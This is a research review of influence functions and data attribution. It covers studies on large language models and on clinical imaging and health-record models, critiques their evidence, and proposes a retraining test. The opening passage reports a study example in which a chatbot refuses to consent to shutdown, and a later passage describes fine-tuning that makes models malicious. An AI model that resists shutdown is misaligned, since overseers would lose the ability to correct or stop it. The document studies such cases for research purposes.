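Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with about 300 million in earlier work. In one of their test cases, a chatbot refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with the dialogue, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about bishops in the American colonies. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared few words with the dialogue but had a related theme. In the highest-ranked one, the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay, and in another a man struggles to survive in a desert.

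Grosse and colleagues concluded that larger models generalise more abstractly. They based this largely on reading the lists of influential text, and people can find a theme in many lists once they know what to look for. The researchers checked the scores against the PBRF rather than retraining, and searched only a fraction of the training text. They also computed the scores for pretrained models, although a fine-tuned model had written the refusal.

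"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" reports that a training passage had a substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. The sentence "Paris is the capital of France" would therefore have almost no influence on the completion "Paris" for the prompt "The capital of France is", even though it states the relevant fact.

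A year later, Li, Zhao and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter chatbots on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. They then checked whether the top-ranked training example for each harmful answer from the fine-tuned models was also harmful. The table gives the success rates in per cent for Llama 2. DataInf is a fast approximation of the inverse Hessian, and representation similarity compares the model's internal states on two texts without using gradients.

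| Harmful share of the data | LiSSA | DataInf | Gradient similarity | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 97.5 |
| 25% | 40.8 | 52.5 | 29.2 | 97.5 |
| 8% | 0.3 | 7.3 | 0.1 | 97.7 |

In the last row, a random choice would succeed 8% of the time. LiSSA and gradient similarity did far worse than chance, so they must have systematically ranked harmless examples higher. The formula in the paper does not normalize the gradients, so a few harmless examples with very large gradients may have ranked first in most of the lists, as happened in the sanity checks on image networks.

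The results were similar when Li and colleagues looked for training examples with the same emotion label as the test sentence. On Llama 2, LiSSA scored 27% and representation similarity scored 89%. All the methods did well on simple arithmetic problems. Sharing a label is a weak standard for influence, for the same reasons as in the class test. The harmful examples are a better standard, because fine-tuning on harmless data alone left the models safe.

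Li and colleagues name three causes:

- **Errors in the inverse Hessian.** They fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters, a technique known as LoRA. They argue that the Hessian then has low rank, so that even light damping reduces the score to gradient similarity. This fits the resemblance between LiSSA and gradient similarity in the table. But it holds only if the damping is large compared with the curvature in the directions of the gradients, which low rank alone does not guarantee.
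- **Uncertain convergence.** The accuracy of the scores was unstable over the course of fine-tuning, so it is unclear at which stage one should compute them.
- **Parameter changes that do not track behaviour.** Fine-tuning on harmful or on harmless data moved the parameters by the same distance, yet only the harmful data raised the rate of harmful answers, from 0.24% to 91%. This is a weak objection, because an influence score also depends on the direction of the change.

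### Tracing facts and reasoning

Chang and colleagues measured relevance and causal effect separately. They trained a model with eight billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text. For each of 5,415 facts, such as which country a particular college is in, they ranked candidate texts with TrackStar and with BM25, the keyword-search formula. They did this with 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia and again with all 365 million passages of the model's training data.

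To measure relevance, they recorded the rank of the first text that states the fact. The *mean reciprocal rank* averages 1/rank, so it is 1 if such a text always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. To measure the effect on the model, they trained the finished model for one more step on each of the ten top-ranked texts separately and averaged the changes in the probability of the right answer.

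| Texts | Ranking | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts stated in the top ten | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 0.592 | 77% | +0.41% |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 0.365 | 50% | +0.90% |
| Training passages | BM25 | 0.687 | 85% | +0.83% |
| Training passages | TrackStar | 0.338 | 52% | +2.11% |
| Training passages | Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 2% | +0.04% |

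BM25 was better at finding texts that state the fact, but the texts TrackStar found changed the model more. Even Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact raised the fact's probability by only 0.52%, less than the texts TrackStar found.

The measure of effect favours gradient methods somewhat, because one training step on z changes the loss on t roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients, which is close to what TrackStar computes. The plain dot product still did worst, often because it picked long, irrelevant passages. The extra step also shows only that a text can raise the probability now, not that the model learned the fact from that text. If the model has already learned from a text, another step on it may have little effect.

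For facts that occur 100 to 1,000 times in the training data, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the two names in it. Some passages were plainly noise. For example, the top passage for Cadillac's origin in Detroit was an announcement of a comics podcast. TrackStar's mean reciprocal rank rose with model size and with training, so influential text may look more relevant in larger models.

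Reasoning may depend on training data differently from factual recall. Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ranked documents containing 2.5 billion tokens by their influence on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Different factual questions had mostly different influential documents. For simple mathematical tasks, a document that influenced one question often had a similar influence on others of the same type. Many of the top documents for these tasks demonstrated the method with formulae or code, which makes them relevant even if they don't contain the answer. For the factual questions, documents that support the answer were among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases, according to Sindlinger and colleagues.

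### Training with and without the relevant text

These studies of facts and reasoning did not establish by retraining which text had taught the model the thing in question. Sindlinger and colleagues did so in four steps:

1. Filter every sentence with a certain property out of the corpus. The property is either a grammatical pattern or a fact about two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland.
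2. Train one model on the full corpus and another, from the same initialization, on what remains.
3. Keep only the test questions that the full model gets right and the other model gets wrong.
4. Compute influence scores for the full model on these questions, and count how many of the ten top-ranked sentences come from the filtered set.

Each test item pairs a correct sentence with one or more incorrect ones, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct sentence and on an incorrect one. This difference should cancel the effect of what the two sentences share.

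They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, and another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia to study facts. Filtering usually had the intended effect on grammar. With the largest corpus, accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally require a negation, fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The next table gives the share of top-ten sentences that came from the filtered set, for the best of three influence methods and the models trained on the most text.

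| Property | Example of a right and a wrong sentence | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% | about equal |
| Words that require negation | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
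| Facts, openly licensed text | – | 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | – | 26% | lower |

Even the lowest of these figures is above chance. If 100 of five million sentences mention both entities of a fact, a random sample of ten will almost never include one of those 100. The scores are clearly related to relevant content, but for most properties, at least half of the listed sentences don't contain it.

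Of the three methods, K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while gradient similarity did worst on all of them. For reflexives and words that require negation, the relevant sentences ranked highly only when the ranking was based on the contrast with an incorrect sentence. To explain an ordinary output this way, one would first have to write a suitable alternative to it.

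### Sentences that name only half of the fact

For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ten sentences under K-FAC named only one of the two entities, for example Paris but not France, and only 19% named both. Some 22% of the sentences, including some already counted above, were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to unit normalization, because it raises the weight of a single name in a very short text.

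Sentences with one entity could still have an effect. Frequent mentions of Paris make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a city. Sindlinger and colleagues did not delete these sentences separately, so we can't tell from their experiment how many are errors. The same uncertainty applies to the grammatical patterns. Many of the sentences from outside the filtered set had a related construction, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for the reflexive. Dai and colleagues showed through deletions that sentences without a pattern can help a model learn it. But possessives like "his" are common in any English text, so finding them near the top is weak evidence that they mattered.

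The filter also worked less well for facts. Accuracy on the facts with enough support in Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Of the roughly 660 facts that the full model had learned, the filtered model got 261 wrong and about 400 right, even without the sentences that the filter caught. The net fall is only about 100 facts, so some 160 others must have changed from wrong to right. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. With Warsaw removed from the text, for example, the model can answer Prague for the Czech Republic. The two models also saw their data in different orders, so retraining noise may have caused some of the changes in both directions. If so, the filtered sentences were not the source of all 261 facts, and a good method would not identify them as the source of every one.

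Subsampling probably distorts the result in the other direction. Sindlinger and colleagues scored a fixed sample of five million sentences, plus all the filtered sentences for the fact in question. At about 25 tokens per sentence, the full corpus would have around 200 million sentences, so the fixed sample was only about a fortieth of it. If the full corpus were scored, relevant sentences would probably make up a smaller share of the top ten. For grammar, the sample preserved the original proportions.

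All these models are small, and the study used one random seed for each corpus size. Chang et al. and Grosse et al. report trends suggesting that larger models might do better, but neither group tested this by retraining a large model without the relevant text.

### When keyword search does better

BM25's performance depended on how Sindlinger and colleagues formed the query. The right and wrong sentences about reflexives differ only in a word like "himself", so a keyword contrast between them finds sentences with exactly that word. For facts, the right and wrong sentences differ only in the answer, so the contrast finds any sentence that mentions the answer. BM25 did much better on facts when the researchers searched with the right sentence alone.

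Published comparisons differ in corpus, queries and task at once, which makes their conflicting results hard to explain. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, therefore built a benchmark in which they could change one thing at a time. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value. Only the documents about a function could have taught the model that value. They varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50 and sometimes added *distractors*, documents that use the test question's wording but are about a different function. For a fact with N documents, they counted how many of those documents ranked in the top N.

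TRAK found about 90% with one document per fact but less than 10% with 50. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. Distractors reduced TRAK's share to zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name that appeared in both the question and the documents.

Keyword search therefore works better than gradient methods when the question shares rare words with its source, especially if many documents repeat the fact, which weakens the gradient methods. The benchmark provides less evidence about when keyword search does worse, because in every setting the shared words were enough to identify the source. It probably does worse on text full of repeated templates. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) inspected rankings for instruction-tuned models in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* and found that BM25 often matched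 documents because they had the same standard instructions, not because they involved a similar task.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the gradient methods' failure to the loss function. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the actual next token in a training document. The usual loss is −log p, and its gradient is

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

The factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to a token, nearly removes the contribution of tokens that the model predicts with confidence. The factor is 0.01 at p = 0.99, compared with 0.5 at p = 0.5. After training, the tokens that the model predicts with confidence often include those that carry a fact. The document's score then averages their contributions with those of many irrelevant tokens, which dilutes them further.

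Using the negative log-odds −log(p / (1 − p)) as the loss removes the factor 1 − p, and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document reduces the dilution. In one test of gradient similarity, with 50 documents per fact plus distractors, the standard score found 1% of the right documents. The new loss alone raised this to 35%, the token selection alone to 30%, and the two together to 100%.

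The model was not trained on the new loss, so using it departs from the original question, but retraining supports the change. For an existing collection of real facts, Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model with eight seeds. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 40 percentage points for TRAK with the new loss, compared with 8 points without it. For EK-FAC, accuracy fell by 46 points with both changes, compared with 30 points with neither. Some of the gap between relevance and causal effect in earlier studies may therefore be due to the loss function, though these experiments covered only fine-tuning and, on the invented facts, single-token answers.

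### Agreement between methods

Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods of ranking training examples, based on four sources of information: loss gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models and shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five data sets each, and compared the methods on 1,000 random documents per combination of model and data set. Rankings from different sources agreed little, and this changed only slightly with the language model or data set. The choice of method therefore matters, because an influence function and BM25, which scores shared words, are likely to select different documents.

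Methods that use the same source agreed better, except that influence functions and gradient similarity had a negligible rank correlation. Even so, the scores from one could predict which of two random documents the other would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this to mean that the two methods agree on the relative importance of individual examples but not on the whole ranking.

That reading is doubtful because a rank correlation already reflects how often two methods put random pairs in the same order. A more likely explanation is that the researchers fitted the predictor separately for each test input, so it could learn when one method reverses the other's order. If the two methods rank documents in similar orders on some inputs and opposite orders on others, the correlations cancel when averaged, but the predictions still succeed. Opposite orders would be a serious disagreement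 for someone reading the explanations.

### Scoring a concept instead of a loss

The loss on a particular output depends on all of its words, including those that have nothing to do with the reader's question. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace it with a measure of one concept. They first find a direction v in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice. If h(t) is the list of activations on test input t, the dot product v · h(t) measures how strongly the trait is present. They then put the gradient of this number in place of the test gradient:

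concept score(z, t) = (1/n) ∇(v · h(t)) · H⁻¹ g(z)

In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while the concept score pointed to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues tested the concept scores by retraining. They fine-tuned models with seven and eight billion parameters on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples, such as bad medical advice. Training on such harmful examples can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations too. On all four data sets, removing the examples with the highest concept scores reduced malice more than removing those with the highest ordinary influence scores. The two kinds of score correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three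 of the data sets.

This is good evidence that a concept score helps find the data behind a general trait. The score is less useful for explaining a single factual answer, because the user must know the relevant concept in advance and be able to find a direction for it. The experiment used malice both to choose the examples and to judge the result, which gave the concept score an advantage over a method that starts from whole answers.

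The benefit was smaller on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a public collection of human-written conversations, which raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. They then kept only the examples that each method ranked safest. The concept score did better than ordinary influence when they kept more than 10% of the data, and slightly worse, though within the margin of error, when they kept very little. Both did worse than a simpler method that takes the dot product of v with the activations on each training example, needs no gradients and runs about 20 times faster. A model trained on the 5% of the data that this method ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of it, and had a malice score of 0.8. However, on one of the artificial data sets, which contained mistakes in school mathematics, the simpler method sometimes failed completely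 to identify the harmful examples.

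## What has been tested on clinical models

A radiologist who doubts a network's reading of a scan might want to see which patients in the training data most influenced it. But few researchers have computed influence scores for clinical models, and fewer have checked them. Most of the evidence on influence functions comes from handwritten digits, photographs and general text, and medical data differ from these in ways that could make the scores more or less reliable.

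### What would count as a test

A direct test on a clinical model would meet three conditions:

1. The model is a deep network of stated size, trained on patient data for a clinical task. Size matters because agreement with retraining was much worse in the larger networks that researchers tried.
2. The scores come from an influence function with an approximate Hessian, since a result for gradient similarity or TracIn may not carry over.
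3. Someone has checked the scores of training examples for individual predictions, by retraining, a removal experiment or a sanity check. Better overall accuracy is not enough, because a method can improve a model without identifying what lies behind any one output.

### Readmission of diabetic patients

In the best-known clinical example, Koh and Liang fitted a logistic regression to data from 20,000 diabetic patients, with 127 features each, to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The original data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the other 21, so three of the four who remained had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

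For one of these children, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The three who had returned were harmful and the fourth was helpful. The problem would have been harder to spot from the model's coefficients, since 14 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child.

The example shows how an instance-level explanation could help a developer find a gap in the data. It is weak evidence about deep networks, because the model is a logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, which meets the assumptions of the derivation. The model also has a separate coefficient for being a child, which only four patients determine. A deep network instead spreads what it learns about children over parameters that thousands of adults also affect, so the four children might not stand out. Anyone who suspected that age was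 the problem could also have found the same four patients by sorting the training data by age.

### Brain tumours

Van, Carey and Wu (2024), in *Robust Influence-based Training Methods for Noisy Brain MRI*, used influence scores to train a network with five convolutional layers to recognise three types of brain tumour. The data were 3,064 images from 233 patients. They added noise to every training image, trained for 10 of the 40 epochs, then used LiSSA to estimate each image's influence on the loss over a clean validation set. They computed the scores for the last layer only.

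In one version of the method, they gave the most harmful images up to twice the normal weight for the remaining epochs, to make training focus more on them. If the scores were literally correct, this should have raised the validation loss. Test accuracy instead rose by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. These gains are similar to or smaller than the spread between the five trials, so they are not good evidence against the scores, but they hardly support them either.

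The other version altered the pixels of a tenth of the training images in the direction indicated by the scores, and accuracy rose by 1.8 to 3.0 points. Van and colleagues did not try random weights or random alterations of the same size, so it is unclear how much of either gain came from the scores. They also did not check any individual score.

Two further studies concern a harder task, outlining the parts of a tumour. In *Tracin in Semantic Segmentation of Tumor Brains in MRI, an Extended Approach*, Torda, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023) trained a U-Net, a standard network for outlining regions in images, on ten scan slices from each of 207 patients with aggressive brain tumours. They trained it to label each pixel as dead tumour core, swelling, active tumour or background. They then computed TracIn scores, which do not use the Hessian, so the results are only indirect evidence about influence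 functions.

Slices from one patient look alike, so the researchers expected them to influence one another more than they influenced slices from other patients. The standard TracIn scores did not show this pattern. Each slice strongly influenced its own prediction, but its influence on other slices was of the same order of magnitude whether or not they came from the same patient. Separate scores for the three tumour regions showed differences between regions, but still none between patients.

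Torda and colleagues also trained the network three times with the same settings and compared the lists of scores. The average cosine similarity was 0.74 for the core, 0.77 for the swelling and 0.49 for the active tumour, and they concluded that the scores are not robust to retraining. Even the higher figures may overstate the agreement about patients. If the scores in each run averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 0.58, and the deviations in one run were unrelated to those in the other, the cosine similarity would be 1/(1 + 0.58²), or about 0.75, even though the two runs did not agree at all on which patients matter more.

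*Influence based explainability of brain tumors segmentation in multimodal Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Torda, Ciardiello and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such scores are faithful. For the core and the swelling, the top ten training regions usually showed the same kind of tissue as the region being explained. For the active tumour, they more often showed the core. The researchers attribute this partly to gradient size, because the network was worst at outlining the core and its gradients there were still large. Outliers caused a similar problem in the sanity checks, but here a whole class of tissue has large gradients.

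Torda and colleagues tested the faithfulness of TracIn scores using the 64 features in the network's last hidden layer. For each feature, they checked whether the training images with the highest scores also resembled the test image most in that feature. They then switched off the features one at a time. Switching off those that followed the TracIn ranking damaged the outlines more than switching off the others. They take this as proof that the scores are faithful to the network's decisions.

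That conclusion is too strong, because the test shows only that the ranking is related to features the network uses. The scores mainly distinguish kinds of tissue, and a network needs features that do the same in order to outline tissue, so any ranking that separates the tissues might pass. The paper defines an influential example as one whose removal strongly affects the trained model, but the researchers did not remove any patient and retrain.

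### Chest X-rays

In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) come closest to meeting all three conditions. They trained a ResNet18 with 11 million parameters to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. Before training, they changed 20% of the positive labels to negative. They then calculated each training image's average influence on the test images that the network misclassified. If the scores work, the mislabeled images should be among the most harmful.

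The same approach had worked well on a small network that distinguishes handwritten 4s from 9s, where a single threshold flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. On the X-rays, images with wrong labels again tended to have higher scores, but their scores overlapped much more with those of correctly labeled images.

Jørgensen and colleagues list the ten most harmful training images for one misclassified X-ray, and three of them had wrong labels. They consider this more than chance would produce, based on 20% of the training labels being wrong. However, they changed only positive labels, and the classes were roughly balanced, so only about 10% of all the images had wrong labels. At that rate, ten random images would include three or more wrong labels 7% of the time, so the result from this single X-ray is weak evidence. At 20%, it would happen about a third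 of the time. The list also contained scans with odd patterns or artefacts, as one would expect if outliers with large gradients rank high.

The scores also cover only the last layer, which contains roughly a thousand of the network's 11 million parameters. Jørgensen and colleagues computed the Hessian for that layer alone and treated it as an approximation of the whole model. With the earlier layers fixed, the model is a logistic regression on the features those layers produce, and the scores ignore how a training image helped to shape those features. The researchers suggest this as one reason for the weaker result. They did not remove any training images to see whether the predictions changed.

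*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) also includes retraining, but it scores stages of training instead of patients. The researchers fine-tuned the last layer of a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network, to detect enlarged hearts. They did this in three stages of 1,000 X-rays each, first from the United States, then Spain, then Vietnam. They estimated how the predictions would have changed without one of the stages. Their method starts from the parameter updates made in that stage and uses the Hessian at each later step to calculate how much of their effect remains at the end.

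They then skipped each stage in turn and repeated the later ones. Across test images, the correlation between the estimated and actual effects was 0.93 for the first stage, 0.98 for the second and 0.74 for the third. An existing method that adds up the estimated effects of single images did about as well, with 0.96, 0.95 and 0.70.

These high correlations show that the method can identify which test images a batch of 1,000 X-rays affected most. Explaining one prediction would require identifying which of the 1,000 X-rays mattered, and the correlations don't show that the method can do this, because errors in the scores of single X-rays could cancel in the total. Since only the last layer changed, the model was again close to a logistic regression on fixed features, where first-order estimates usually work well. The correlation was still lowest for the last stage, although Zhang and colleagues'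 error bound suggests that late stages should be the easiest.

Removal experiments on chest X-rays have been done for a different method. Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *Data Valuation for Medical Imaging Using Shapley Value and Application to a Large-Scale Chest X-ray Dataset*, scored each training image by its *data Shapley value*, which is the change in a model's performance when the image is added to a subset of the training data, averaged over many subsets. Removing the images with high values made pneumonia detection worse, and removing those with low values improved it. These values measure how useful an image is overall, so the method would give the same list of images for every prediction.

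### No clear test so far

The table compares the studies that computed influence scores or similar quantities with the three conditions.

| Study | Deep network on a clinical task | Approximate Hessian | Check of scores for individual predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang, readmission | No, logistic regression | Yes | Yes, a deliberately created fault |
| Van and colleagues, tumour type | Yes, but small and without a parameter count | Last layer only | No, only overall accuracy |
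| Torda and colleagues (2023), tumour outlines | Yes, without a parameter count | No | Yes, repeated training, with poor stability |
| Torda and colleagues (2024), tumour outlines | Yes, without a parameter count | No | Indirect, by switching off features |
| Zhang and colleagues, enlarged heart | Yes, with only the last layer fine-tuned | Yes | Retraining, but for stages of 1,000 images |
| Jørgensen and colleagues, fluid around the lungs | Yes, 11 million parameters | Last layer only | Partly, with wrong labels and mostly for averages |

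On a lenient reading, the study by Jørgensen and colleagues meets all three conditions. It would then be weak evidence that last-layer scores can find wrong labels, but it would not show whether the scores identify the patients whose data influenced a particular prediction.

A limited search of arXiv and PubMed in December 2026 found no study that clearly meets the conditions. The search covered medical language models, foundation models for pathology and radiology (large networks that others adapt to specific tasks), and models of health records. Such a study may still exist, and the search could easily have missed one in a clinical journal. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey of methods for explaining networks that analyse brain scans, describes influence functions among the example-based methods and calls that class "still evolving".

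Researchers also use other methods to select training data for medical language models. In *Perturbation-Based Data Selection for Medical Question Answering*, Wu, Yu and Rus (2026) adapted MedGemma-4B, a medical model with about four billion parameters, using small sets of exam-style questions. They slightly disturbed the model's internal representation of each question and chose questions according to how much the answer changed. With 128 questions, their better method reached an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that weights all answer classes equally) of 48.3, compared with 45.1 for random questions from the same pool. The advantage varied between data sets. The perturbation scores rank questions for training in general and do not explain any individual answer.

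### Several records from one patient

Most computer vision experiments treat training examples as separate items. Clinical data often contain many records of the same person, and these can be nearly identical. An explanation that scores each record separately can miss a patient whose records together had a large influence on the prediction.

The earlier model with one parameter b and identical training examples shows how large this error can be. With five copies instead of two, deleting one lowers b by 0.005, while deleting all five lowers it by 0.98. If the copies were five scans of one patient, each scan would seem almost irrelevant, although the model learned b entirely from that patient.

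Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, directly measured how training on a patient's records affects predictions for that patient, without using influence functions. They used four large data sets of electrocardiograms (ECGs), chest X-rays and health records, and split each patient's records by date. For each data set, they trained 200 models, each on the earlier records of a random half of the patients. Each patient was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from the rest. Comparing the two groups' predictions on the patient's later records shows how training on the earlier ones changed the predictions.

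The average effect was small, but for some records the predicted probability of a condition shifted by more than 70 percentage points. In the largest ECG data set, some significant effects appeared on records made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. When the researchers divided the models into two random groups instead, no record showed a significant difference.

In emergency-department records, a patient's history significantly changed 2.25% of later predictions by a random forest (a large set of decision trees), 0.12% by a neural network and 0.04% by a logistic regression. These changes can harm patients, because when people returned with a condition that their earlier records did not show, models trained on those records were more likely to miss it.

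Such cases are a good reason to want instance-level explanations. If a network misses a heart attack because it learned from the same patient's healthy ECGs, a list of harmful training examples should include those ECGs. Nobody has tested whether influence functions would find them.

### Rare diseases and hospital-specific signals

Rare diseases could make influence scores more or less reliable. If only three training patients had a disease, each probably has a large effect on the prediction for a fourth, and large effects are easier to distinguish from retraining noise. But influence functions underestimate an effect most when few other patients constrain the model in the same direction, as would happen here. A list of the ten most influential patients would also include at least seven without the disease, and a doctor might reasonably question their relevance.

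Scans also contain signs of where they were made, such as the type of machine or the markers that staff place in the picture. If one hospital treats most of the severe cases, a network can learn to associate its scans with severe disease. A faithful explanation would then list patients from that hospital, and a doctor might mistake them for medically similar cases. A developer who knows each patient's hospital could use the same list to spot the pattern.

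### Pretraining data that nobody can search

Influence functions can only score training examples that the user has access to. Hospitals often adapt a model that another organisation trained, and they may not know what data it was trained on. *Position* (2026), a paper on the use of treatment outcomes in medical AI, lists the data behind many medical models and warns that for some of them the boundary between training data and data used afterwards is unclear.

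Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on its own notes, then uses an influence function to explain why the model recommended a certain dose. If the model learned the dose from a textbook during pretraining, the influence function will still rank the hospital's notes, and a reader can't tell from the ranking that the main source is missing.

### Showing one patient's record to explain another's

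An explanation that displays training examples reveals that certain people's records were in the training data. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, point out that learning that someone belonged to a group of patients with a particular condition can reveal that the person has it, or that doctors suspected it. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) treats the same kind of disclosure as an attack and tests whether outsiders could achieve it with a health-record model, but such an explanation would disclose the information without an attack.

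Removing names may not solve the problem. Tonekaboni and colleagues explain that under the European Union's data protection law, records with names replaced by codes generally still count as personal data. In the United States, the more common way to de-identify health records is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, but the hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. A rare disease, an age and a date may together be enough to identify a patient. A system could show only a short summary of each influential case, but the doctor would then have less information for judging the case.

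Privacy protection can also reduce the effects that an explanation is supposed to identify. *Differential privacy* limits how much a model can learn from any one record or patient during training. When Knolle and colleagues applied the limit to records, significant effects remained, because a patient with many records could still affect the model through all of them. When they applied it to patients, at most two later records were affected at any setting they tried, but the models became less accurate. An influence function would still produce a ranked list for such a model, even though no single patient had much effect on it.

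### A feasible test

A convincing test would not need the largest medical models. A research group could take a network with tens of millions of parameters, fine-tune all its layers on chest X-rays or ECGs from about 5,000 patients, and compute influence scores with EK-FAC. It would add up the scores of each patient's records and average them over several trained models. For a set of test predictions chosen in advance, including some errors and some rare conditions, it would then fine-tune the network again without one of these groups:

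- the 50 patients with the highest total scores for the prediction
- the 50 patients whose records are most similar to the test record, according to the model's internal representation
- 50 random patients with the same mix of diagnoses, hospitals and numbers of records as the high-scoring group

The random group shows whether the scores do more than pick out a diagnosis or a hospital. If removing these similar patients changes the prediction as much as removing the high-scoring ones, there is little reason to choose the list with an influence function.

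With 20 predictions, three groups and ten random seeds, this takes 600 fine-tuning runs, plus ten on the full data. At half an hour each, the runs take about 305 hours on one graphics processor, roughly a twentieth of what Dai and colleagues used for their grammar experiments.

Ten seeds should be enough to detect effects of a useful size. Suppose the log-odds of a diagnosis vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3, and runs with the same seed have a correlation of 0.5. The average difference over ten pairs then has a standard error of about 0.095. A shift of two standard errors, or 0.19, would move a probability of 50% by about five percentage points.

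This experiment would test groups of 50 patients. To test single patients, the researchers could use the design of Knolle and colleagues. Because each of their 200 models trains on a random half of the patients, the same runs measure the average effect of every patient on every test prediction. The standard error of each effect is about 0.14 times the standard deviation between models, so most patients' effects would still be too small to distinguish from noise, but the largest would be detectable.

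Patients who return with new records offer an especially good comparison. A patient's earlier records changed the later prediction in some cases but not in many others, even though the earlier and later records were just as similar. The researchers could match the two kinds of case by similarity, so that similarity search could not tell them apart. If the influence scores were clearly larger where the earlier records had changed the prediction, they would contain information about the model that similarity between records does not provide.

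For either experiment, the researchers would need to know that the patients they remove were not in the pretraining data. Otherwise the model could still have learned from them, and removing them from the fine-tuning data might change little even if the influence scores were right.
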